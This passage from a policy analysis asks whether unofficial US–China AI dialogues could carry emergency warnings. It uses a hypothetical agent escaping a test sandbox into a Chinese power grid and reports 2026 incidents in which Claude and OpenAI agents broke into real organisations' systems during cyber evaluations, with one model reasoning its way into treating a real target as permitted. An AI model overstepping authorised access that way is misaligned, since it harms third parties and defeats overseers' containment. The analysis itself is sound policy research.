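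The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote in *Please Stop Breathlessly Reporting Every Unofficial U.S. Interaction with Russia, Please* that most unofficial initiatives "go nowhere", although they let people float risky ideas and occasionally restart official talks. He was writing about three former officials from Republican administrations and an academic who had met Russians privately during the Biden administration. None of them was close to Biden. Americans in the AI dialogues could also lack close ties to the president in an emergency under Trump, since several of the best-known participants served under Obama or Biden.

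A worse possibility is that the channel works but carries deception. In *'Spies and Lies'*, an interview with Kuo (2023), the Australian analyst Alex Joske described the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that foreigners considered unusually close to China's leaders. Joske found that a bureau of the Ministry of State Security had run it from the start. Its undercover officers told visitors that China would rise peacefully and inevitably become a democracy, and offered to arrange meetings with leaders. The US embassy treated many of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Joske believes that contacts with the forum helped shape the US policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder".

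Joske's case did not involve AI, and the officers had years to win people's confidence. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a reserve channel, because foreigners valued the forum for its access to leaders, which is also the first thing they would look for in an emergency contact. Founders Pledge, which favours such dialogues, reports one interviewee's complaint that some were "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. It recommends briefing participants beforehand, debriefing them afterwards and comparing what people hear in different dialogues. These precautions would help between meetings, but few would be possible in a sudden emergency.

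Suspicion can also discredit a messenger at home. The Soviet and East German security services placed agents in Western peace movements during the Cold War, and one Reagan administration official described Pugwash figures as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". An American scientist who brought the White House a warning from Beijing might meet the same suspicion, even if the warning was genuine.

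The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is friendlier to talks and crisis channels, but warns against letting them lead to binding limits. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain planned their fleets around agreed limits, which Japan abandoned in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. The institute argues that AI would be harder to monitor than battleships because a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. The warning applies most directly to a proposal that both countries suspend a dangerous training run, since a government that stopped would have trouble knowing whether the other had.

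The charity Founders Pledge draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Soviet weapons. Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme and later defected, wrote that his colleagues were sure the Americans had kept a secret programme. They took the defensive research at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, as evidence. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have shown the Soviets that they were wrong. Alibek's account only partly supports this. He wrote that the Soviets had "no doubt" about the American programme even without concrete evidence, so a visiting scientist's assurances might not have changed their minds.

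Sceptics also expect talks to drift away from safety. They usually cite Geneva, where, according to Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), the Chinese delegation wanted relief from export controls. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, looks for a way to make the new dialogue work in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but concedes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated disputes. Unofficial talks have had a similar problem. According to Santoro (2022), in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, the first rounds of the nuclear dialogue were unfocused and dwelt on the news, and the Chinese side brought mainly "pre-cooked talking points".

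### Chinese doubts and the intelligence argument

Chinese sceptics mostly question American motives. On 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI dangers "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), American calls for a slowdown had come across in China as a bid to protect the US lead. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media accusing the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

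In a May essay summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wrote that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. CCTV News complained that Western AI safety circles were small and elite and had too few Chinese members, yet constantly discussed China. It asked who would set the rules.

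None of them rejected unofficial meetings. Guo had confirmed in May that the two presidents had agreed to hold an official dialogue, and Cai supports the exchange of incident reports. A Chinese expert who thought the meetings worthless could, however, just stay away. These suspicions could still affect how Beijing received a warning. An official who believes Americans use safety to hold China back might take an alert about a Chinese model as a pretext for shutting it down.

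In July 2026, former American officials argued that even dialogue for its own sake would help American security, in response to the worry that the United States would give away more than it gained (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to lose sight of China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

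Chu was speaking of official talks, but people make the same argument for unofficial ones. Founders Pledge suggests watching who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the other participants ignore an eminent scientist who worries about safety. It quotes Santoro as saying that the United States benefits greatly from unofficial nuclear dialogues because China publishes so little, even though the Chinese participants share less than the Americans.

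This is a reasonable reply to Blumenthal, since both countries collect information and the more secretive one may have more to lose. But it does little to show that the contacts would work in an emergency. It may even make them less useful, because a Chinese scientist who reads that Americans hope to exploit his country's weaknesses has good reason not to tell them about a failure. Guest and Williams list unintended disclosure of capabilities as a possible downside of these dialogues, while Chu presents something very similar as a benefit.

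### The questions in dispute

The supporters of a reserve channel, the people who would confine unofficial ties to preparation, and the sceptics disagree on four questions:

- **Reach and belief.** Could a participant get a warning to someone able to act on it in time, and would that person believe it?
- **Survival of a break.** Would unofficial contacts keep working if Washington and Beijing stopped talking, or would they lose their permission and influence at the same moment?
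- **What participants may say.** Could they describe a dangerous system usefully without revealing secrets or breaking the law?
- **Use beside an official line.** Once the incident channel opens, would unofficial contacts still have a job to do, or would they mainly add confusion?

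## Whether a warning would reach a decision-maker in time and be believed

Suppose an American AI company is testing how well an agent can break into computers. Its engineers believe the test is sealed off from the internet, but a configuration error lets the agent reach the network of a Chinese power operator and break in. An engineer notices on a Friday evening in California, when it is already Saturday in Beijing. One of the company's scientists has attended US–China AI dialogues for years and knows a professor at a Beijing institute through them. She wants Chinese leaders to learn that the intrusion was an accident before they decide how to respond. The official incident channel has not opened yet, so she thinks of calling the professor.

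Her message is mainly an assurance, the kind of message unofficial contacts are least suited to convey. It is also a warning, because the agent may still be active and the operator may not know it is there.

### Four hand-offs

Before the scientist can send the warning, company executives have to tell her what the security team knows about the agent's actions and let her call a foreigner about it. Lawyers may object, since American law and company rules limit what she can say. Executives may want to tell Washington first or wait until the investigators know more.

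The dialogues help most at the next step, her call to the professor, because he knows her voice and her work, and they may already have discussed what "loss of control" means. But he may not pick up on a weekend. He may also prefer not to hear the news, since a Chinese citizen who learns of an intrusion into the power grid before the authorities do will have to explain how. If his institute requires approval for foreign contacts, he might ask for a formal email and wait for permission to reply.

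The professor then has to reach an official. The officials he knows best have probably attended a dialogue as observers or received his institute's reports, so they are more likely to handle foreign affairs than power grids. Such an official can refuse the message by saying that it belongs to another department. That might happen several times, and each person who passes the message on has to vouch for an American he has never met.

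Finally, the official has to get the message to a leader who can delay a response. The leader's staff will probably want the power operator to confirm the intrusion first, which is reasonable but takes time. The security services may already have reported an attack. An official who contradicts them on the word of a foreign scientist takes a considerable personal risk.

Almost no public information exists on how long these last two steps would take. Xiao and Zhu don't say how quickly Tsinghua's summary reports reach a minister, or whether anyone at the institute could phone one at night. Someone as senior as Fu Ying could presumably get a warning to a minister faster than a written report would. Chinese leaders have also met visiting experts in person, though by appointment. The professor might need an hour to pass on the message if he has the right mobile number, but without it the message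 might never arrive.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Some invented numbers show how quickly small risks add up. Suppose each hand-off has a probability of 0.8 of succeeding in time, and that one success or failure does not affect the others. The message arrives only if all four succeed:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So the chain fails more often than it works, even if each person does their part four times out of five. If the professor knew someone on the leader's staff and could skip a step, the chance of the warning getting through would rise to 51%.

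The scientist could also ask a colleague to contact a retired Chinese diplomat with his own route to the leadership. If the two chains have nobody in common, the probability that both fail is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35, so the message gets through about 65% of the time.

The two routes may well lead to the same official, however, since the dialogues share so many people. In that case, a warning has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, of reaching him through each chain, and about 0.76 of reaching him through at least one. He must then pass it on, which lowers the total to 0.76 × 0.8, or about 61%. The second chain still helps, but no number of extra chains could raise the total above 80%, because he has only an 80% chance of passing the warning on.

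Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. A single chain works 13% of the time if the probability of success at each hand-off is 0.6, and 81% of the time if it is 0.95. The 65% for two separate chains is probably too high, because a public holiday or an instruction to stop talking to Americans could block both at once.

### Detection and notification in 2026

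The calculation starts when the company already knows what its agent has done, but in the real incidents of 2026, companies took weeks or months to find out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, and for up to three months neither Anthropic nor, as far as it could tell, the organisations noticed anything. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on Monday 27 July, which was fairly quick given the weekend, but it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. An American company might find it much harder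 to reach the right person at a Chinese power operator.

A fourth incident came to light in August, seven months after it happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a group of records that included this incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The scientist should be careful about telling Beijing that there has been only one intrusion, because her company is unlikely to know that on the first night. The tests involved each ran for about 10 to 34 hours, so an agent can start and finish such an attack before anyone reviews its actions.

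The best public record of how this kind of news moves through a government comes from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government found out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which arranges the documents as a timeline.

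| Australian date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 4 days |
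| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 days |

OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency and supply evidence. The agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. High-level contact did not help much either. Richard Marles was acting prime minister when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and he said that Altman did not mention the breach.

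The email described a vulnerability, and the agent had finished its work nearly three months earlier, so officials would surely move faster on a report of an agent active in a power grid. Still, the news took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office, even though Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect OpenAI of spying for Washington. The delay is some evidence for the value of personal contacts, since a company scientist who knew an Australian security official could have telephoned instead of writing to an address for the public.

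Part of the delay came from the government's own procedures. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a report by the prime minister's department, found that these were well designed for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident of this kind. Officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how unusual the case was. The reviewers also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. If Chinese procedures resemble Australian ones, a Chinese duty officer will treat the intrusion as an attack by default, and may not know how to handle a professor's message saying it was something else.

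### Bayes' rule and the leader's decision

If the message gets through, the leader has to decide how much it should change his mind. Under Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, that depends on how likely an accident seemed before the message came and on how much likelier such a message is after an accident than after an attack.

Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, Beijing expects 20 of every 100 intrusions like this one to be accidents and 80 to be attacks. If a reassuring message follows 60% of accidents and 20% of attacks, Beijing would receive one after 12 accidents and 16 attacks. Since 12 of these 28 messages follow accidents, a leader who receives one should raise his estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 43%.

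If a message follows 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, it would follow 18 of 20 accidents and 8 of 80 attacks. A leader who receives it should then raise the estimated probability of an accident from 20% to 69%.

In a shorter form of the same rule, the leader multiplies his starting odds by this figure of three or nine, called the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 for an accident become 3 to 4 with the weaker message and 9 to 4 with the stronger one.

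With the weaker message, 8 accidents and 64 attacks produce no message, so a leader who hears nothing should lower his estimate of the probability of an accident to 11%. If Beijing has come to expect a call after an accident, a message stuck with the wrong department therefore makes an attack look more likely.

But the scientist is only asking the leader to wait while the operator checks, so the leader does not have to be convinced. At a 20% chance of an accident, waiting is the better choice if retaliating against an accident would be more than four times as bad as waiting during an attack. At 43%, it only has to be about 1.3 times as bad. So even the weaker message could change the decision. But a leader who thinks a blackout is about to begin may think waiting is very dangerous, and then neither message may be enough.

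### What would make the message more convincing

An attacker who wanted to avoid retaliation would send the same message as an honest company, ideally through the same scientist. If attackers were as likely to send it as honest companies, the leader would learn nothing from it about the sender's honesty. To be evidence of honesty, the message has to include something an attacker could not or would not provide.

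Their acquaintance offers a little of this. The professor has known the scientist for years, and she would lose his trust, and probably her place in the dialogues, if she lied to him. But this gives him reason to believe only that she is sincere. If an American intelligence agency had secretly used the company's agent, she might know nothing about it and repeat a false story in good faith. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman said that the dialogue with Tsinghua takes place in a context of "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust, and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. The professor's trust in the scientist will carry much less weight with a leader who knows neither of them personally and distrusts her government.

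Technical detail is less persuasive than it seems, because an attacker could also say exactly which machine the agent entered and when. The scientist's details point to an accident rather than an attack only if an attacker would lose something by sharing them. Details that let the operator expel the agent and find everything it left behind meet that condition, since few attackers would willingly give up their access.

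For the same reason, Beijing has much better grounds for believing the scientist if she calls before the operator has detected anything. An attacker whose intrusion has gone unnoticed would normally keep quiet, whereas one who has just been caught has every reason to plead an accident. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Australian agency might never have found the breach without the company's email. Even an early call would not be proof, because a state might sacrifice one intrusion to draw attention away from another.

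Companies can also support their account by taking steps that a government hiding an operation would be reluctant to allow. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious records, later published the transcript of the most worrying incident, and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its records and staff. But METR's initial agreement runs for eight weeks, which is far too long to inform a decision that Beijing might make over a weekend. Chinese officials also might not regard an American evaluator as independent.

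A second messenger does more to help the message reach the leader than to make the leader believe it. Two independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would together give a ratio of nine. But if the scientist's colleague repeats the same assurance from the same company, the leader learns hardly anything new.

The incidents have probably made accidents easier to believe. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving misaligned agents, so a Chinese analyst now has many precedents for an intrusion that nobody ordered. If these precedents raised Beijing's starting estimate of the probability of an accident from 20% to 50%, a message with a likelihood ratio of three would raise it to 75%. Attackers may also use the precedents as an excuse. If that risk halved the message's ratio to 1.5, the estimate would reach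 60%, still higher than the 43% in the original example.

### Accident and intent

The scientist will be tempted to explain why the agent did it, and this could backfire. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, after a fuller analysis, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was a permitted target. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

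Nothing suggests that the July explanation was dishonest. But if officials in Beijing had accepted a similar account of the power-grid intrusion and then read the correction two months later, many would have concluded that the Americans had lied. The scientist would do better to say what the agent did, who was running it and what the company has shut down, and to leave the agent's reasoning for later.

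This would also ease the conflict between speed and detail. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". Anthropic informed the affected organisations within days but later had to revise its explanation. A short first message, limited to facts the company has confirmed, would avoid most of the delay and most of the need for later corrections, though it would give Beijing less to check.

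"Accident" is an ambiguous word here. No one at the company wanted the agent in the power network, but the agent may have worked for hours to get in. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the intrusion was an accident when the company had built the agent, trained it to attack and failed to contain it.

The two governments have argued about intent before. In 2015 they agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and says that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign, the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing did not accept the explanation, and Kimmel lists the bombing among the events after which China pulled back from talks.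 Since an official apology did not settle that dispute over intent, a call between two researchers is unlikely to settle one in an AI crisis.

### Speaking for a government by mistake

The scientist can truthfully say that her company gave no order to enter the power network, but she cannot speak for the US government. That distinction could easily get lost as people pass her message on. She tells the professor that "we" didn't mean it, the professor tells the official that the Americans say it was an accident, and the official tells his leader that Washington has denied responsibility. The leader now believes he has an official statement, even though nobody has lied.

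The leader might then ask the American embassy to confirm the scientist's message. If the company has not yet told Washington, the embassy will truthfully answer that it knows nothing about an intrusion. The leader may think the Americans have changed their story, and he would then trust the message less than if he had never mistaken it for an official one.

The reply can go wrong in the same way. The professor might tell the scientist that Beijing understands and will not retaliate, because the official he spoke to seemed calm. If she passes that on to the White House as a Chinese promise, American officials could relax their defences, or feel betrayed when Beijing retaliates after all. There is no public record of such a mistake in the AI dialogues, but that proves little because there is also no record of participants carrying an urgent message about an AI system.

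Participants may also be too hopeful about what governments will do. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The second group thought progress more feasible on nearly every topic, while the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress. The survey was tiny, Kimmel knew most of the respondents, and he did not ask about emergencies. Still, if the difference is real, someone like the scientist may hear more goodwill in an ambiguous reply than a former negotiator would.

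Some precautions would reduce the danger. The scientist could begin by saying that she speaks only for her company and that no government asked her to call. She could also send her message in writing, in English and Chinese, so that the professor can forward it instead of summarising a conversation. Her company could tell American officials before she calls. That would protect her message if the leader checks it with the embassy, but it adds another hand-off, and the officials might tell her not to call.

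## Whether contacts would survive a political break

The scientist in California is assuming that the professor's institute will still let him take her call. An intrusion into a power grid is the kind of event that leads governments to cancel meetings and stop answering the telephone. Since 1999, the US and Chinese governments have both done this in disputes unrelated to AI.

### Four breaks in official contact

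The table's dates for 1999 and 2001 come mainly from *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a chronology for the US Congress. For 2022, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) lists what Beijing cut, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) gives the date when the maritime safety talks resumed.

| Break | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
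|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | A call from President Clinton; military contacts; talks on arms control, proliferation and human rights | About five days for the call, eight months for military contacts | Beijing found the American apologies inadequate |
| Collision of a US EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | The US ambassador's calls; then, on American orders, many military exchanges | Almost 12 hours before a first meeting; 20 months before senior defence talks | None for the unanswered calls; the Pentagon said it "wasn't business as usual" |
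| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks; cooperation on migrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs; climate talks | 20 months for the maritime safety talks | Pelosi went despite China's "strong opposition" |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | A call from the US defence secretary | China refused the call outright | By shooting down the balloon, Washington had failed to create a "proper atmosphere" |

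The Belgrade bombing killed three Chinese journalists. In a 2019 study for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University reconstructs how China's leaders responded. They met on the morning of 8 May, believed the bombing was deliberate, and decided to demand an official apology, a full investigation, prompt disclosure of the results and severe punishment for those responsible. Clinton first responded by briefly expressing regret to reporters while defending the air campaign. The leaders thought this insincere and cut off the talks on the afternoon of 9 May. When Clinton then tried the year-old presidential hotline, China declined to arrange the call. President Jiang Zemin spoke to him on 14 May, after Clinton had apologised publicly and signed a book of condolence.

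Wu thinks a prompt apology might have brought a very different reaction. He also faults Beijing for deciding too early that "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had planned the attack. Jiang and his premier, Zhu Rongji, had argued for closer ties with Washington, which made it hard for them to recommend restraint. Chinese participants in the AI dialogues could face a similar difficulty, since their colleagues know they have American friends.

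In 2001 the Chinese leaders quickly concluded that the collision was an accident, according to Wu, but China still held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. By then the two governments were arguing over who was to blame and whether Washington would apologise. In an AI crisis, one government might likewise believe the other's assurance that nobody ordered an AI agent's intrusion, and the two might still barely speak.

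American accounts of the first hours after the collision differ. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, who was a senior State Department official for East Asia during the crisis, recalls that Ambassador Joseph Prueher asked for a meeting at about eight on a Sunday morning and found nobody at the Foreign Ministry. Many of the leaders were apparently out planting trees for Arbor Day, and the ministry seemed to have no round-the-clock operations centre. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I*, Prueher says that the ministry "weren't accepting any phone calls from us". A caller may be unable to tell an empty office from a deliberate refusal, though they are very different problems.

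The Chinese account is different again. *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009) describes a Foreign Ministry official hurrying to see Prueher that same day on the leadership's instructions. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister, was changing planes in Nice at the time. He complains that six hours after the collision the US Pacific Command published a statement that asked for its plane and crew but did not mention the missing Chinese pilot. Wu notes that PLA officers had objected to such flights at a meeting in Honolulu the year before, and that the Americans had refused to change them. Wu thinks President Bush would have done much better to contact Jiang privately than to make demands in public.

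Johnson drew two further lessons about how the Chinese system worked. The Foreign Ministry promised American diplomats access to the crew on the second day, but the military kept them waiting until late on the third. A professor whose best contact is a diplomat might get a similar promise that other agencies ignore. Johnson's second lesson, that the talks virtually stopped when Jiang left for Latin America, is doubtful, because Tang recalls Jiang putting Vice President Hu Jintao in charge before leaving, and Wu describes intense bargaining while Jiang was away.

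The Bush administration also cut contacts. It told US officials to suspend social contacts with Chinese officials, and some even refused to meet visiting Chinese scholars. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then approved military exchanges only case by case.

Later breaks have followed a similar course. In 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation on climate and drugs over a dispute about Taiwan, so it could presumably suspend the new AI Dialogue over another. The maritime talks, last held in December 2021, resumed in April 2024. They were the third military channel to reopen since Biden and Xi met in November 2023, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024).

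The balloon incident came in the middle of this gap. Washington had just called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Within hours of an American fighter shooting down the balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. China refused, and a Chinese spokesman quoted by The Washington Times (2023) said this was because of the "irresponsible and erroneous" use of force.

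A few small contacts have survived even a severe break. Kan's chronology records that a Chinese delegation, including PLA officers, visited the United States from 9 to 20 May 1999 to discuss air traffic control. The delegation toured an American air force base ten days after China's leaders met about the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Under the 2008 agreement on the Defense Telephone Link, one government requests a call and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff would pick up for test calls and holiday greetings. On sensitive matters, he said, they would promise to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen". In March 2009, after Chinese vessels surrounded an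 American surveillance ship, the phone "just rang", a Pentagon adviser recalled. The two sides spoke about a day later.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains China's objection to crisis hotlines by comparing them to seatbelts that encourage drivers to speed. Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast. If commanders can resolve a collision by telephone, the Americans have less reason to keep their distance, so a hotline that makes each encounter safer may lead to more encounters. Beijing would rather address what it sees as the root cause, Washington's refusal to respect its core interests. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is the weaker side and cannot be as open.

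This reasoning is coherent, and Americans might share it if a rival regularly flew surveillance missions near them. A Chinese official might similarly suspect that an incident line for AI lets American companies keep testing dangerous agents on the internet, as long as someone calls afterwards. The argument is weaker for AI, though, because Chinese companies build agents too, and Beijing may one day need to use the line itself.

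The other obstacle is internal. Freeman and McFarland write that junior Chinese officials who talk to a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak before the top leaders have consulted and agreed on a response, which can take days. A professor has at least as much reason to stay silent, since he has no official duty to talk to foreigners in a crisis and nobody to protect him if he does.

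The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve, exert pressure and prevent accidental escalation. From this the article infers that China's leaders see no immediate danger of escalation when they don't answer, and are worried when they do.

The contrast between 2020 and 2023 supports this. In 2020, when parts of the PLA feared an American attack, China took General Milley's reassuring call. In 2023, the US had already shot down the balloon, and Beijing had little to gain from an American explanation. But relying on this rule would be dangerous. If Johnson is right about 2001, nobody answered at first because nobody was at work, and an American who took that silence as a sign of calm would have been badly mistaken.

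Chinese leaders have also used crisis contacts when they saw a purpose in them. In March 1996, during the confrontation over Chinese missile tests near Taiwan, a deputy foreign minister spent a day in talks with Clinton's national security adviser. In 1998, according to RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, Clinton used the presidential hotline to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from nuclear tests. On the disputed border with India, at least six lines let Chinese and Indian battalion and brigade commanders speak immediately, without the 48-hour wait. So the Chinese system allows fairly junior people to talk to a rival if their leaders have approved the arrangement beforehand. Engineers might get similar permission for a narrow technical purpose, but people who had only met by chance at a conference would not have it.

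### How the unofficial AI dialogues fared

None of Beijing's eight countermeasures of August 2022 covered unofficial exchanges, and the AI dialogues whose dates are public mostly carried on.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met about every six months on average from October 2019 to February 2025. They kept meeting through the pandemic, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon incident, though some rounds had to move online or to third countries. They had held two more rounds by June 2026, a slightly slower pace, but no public evidence links the change to politics.

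The military AI dialogue run by INHR and CNAS also continued while US–China relations were bad. The discussions that led to its December 2024 testing standards must have started in about early 2023, when the official military talks were still suspended.

IDAIS has never faced a break like the one in 2022. Its scientists first met in October 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks. The series did continue through the chip disputes of 2025, with a meeting in Shanghai that July. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held a session of its AI series by video in February 2025, when the pandemic was no longer a reason to avoid travel. Cost, convenience or politics could explain that choice.

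The number of dialogues has also grown. Kimmel cites a Concordia AI count of 12 track two dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, and says that many important risks came to light in such meetings during the two years when the governments held no AI talks. Such a count leaves out dialogues that quietly ended, so it probably makes unofficial ties look more durable than they are. The unofficial nuclear dialogue, for example, survived 15 years of disputes but ended in 2019 when its American sponsor stopped funding it.

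Continuing to meet is also a fairly easy test to pass, because a group can keep to its schedule while its members say less to each other. In Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass said that progress in the Tsinghua dialogue had been "very jagged" and that some rounds seemed to produce none. Edelman said that the wider political relationship had been one of the dialogue's main obstacles.

The crew of the EP-3 came home after 11 days, and Jiang took Clinton's call within a week. A group that meets every six months could miss either crisis completely without cancelling a meeting. It would be more useful to know whether its members phoned each other in August 2022 or February 2023, and what they were free to say. Participants have talked publicly about their meetings but have said almost nothing about any such calls.

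The best evidence that unofficial contacts can work during a break comes from outside AI. Freeman and McFarland, like Founders Pledge, credit track two participants with alerting the Pentagon to the PLA's fears in 2020, when the two governments were expelling journalists and closing consulates. The two sources may be relying on the same account. In July 2023 China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, received Henry Kissinger, by then a private citizen, in Beijing, a month after declining to meet the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. But Beijing chose the visitor and the time, and Kissinger had earned that access over half a century.

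### What wears the ties down

A political break does its damage quickly. Restrictions on travel, investigations and a shortage of money can do as much over several years.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. In 2020, the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-connected institutions. Meeting in third countries avoids both kinds of restriction, and IDAIS has never met in the United States. Meetings elsewhere keep the scientists in touch but give Chinese participants little chance to get to know the American officials who would have to act on a warning.

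Fear of investigation may discourage even people who have done nothing wrong from using these contacts. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and some of the cases failed. American scientists who remember those cases may hesitate to call a counterpart in Beijing about a security incident without a lawyer's approval. Chinese participants face similar risks at home, with fewer legal protections.

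Money is a weakness mainly on the American side. Freeman and McFarland both worked at the United States Institute of Peace until it shut down, so they have a personal interest in the subject. They argue that the hollowing out of the institute and of the Wilson Center, another body funded by Congress, weakens useful channels to China, because independent institutions close to the US government have long had special standing there. The best documented AI dialogues have relied more on private donors. That protects them from budget cuts in Washington, but a private donor can lose interest, as the Pentagon did with the nuclear dialogue. Private money also cannot provide the closeness to government that Freeman and McFarland value.

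The dialogues also depend on a small number of people. The Brookings series has continued after two of its founders, John Allen and Chris Meserole, left Brookings, which suggests that institutions can replace an organiser. Someone like Fu Ying, who connects the Tsinghua project, IDAIS and the Foreign Ministry, would be harder to replace. Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton are in their late seventies. Kissinger died four months after his last visit to Beijing, and no private American has had comparable access to Chinese leaders since.

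### When the emergency causes the break

The AI dialogues continued in 2022 and 2023 partly because the two governments were quarreling over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon, not over AI. Nobody in Beijing had reason to blame computer scientists for either, and AI experts could keep meeting without seeming to excuse what the United States had done.

An AI emergency would remove that protection. China-US Focus has warned that an accidental cyberattack could "swiftly escalate into a confrontation" between the two countries. In the power-grid case, the scientist works for the company whose agent broke in. A Chinese investigator would see her as a possible accomplice, and the professor may have to explain his long record of meetings with her. Taking her call would therefore be dangerous for him, even though their relationship is what makes it worth taking. Kimmel, looking back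 at the balloon incident, thinks even an official AI hotline could go unused in a politically sensitive incident.

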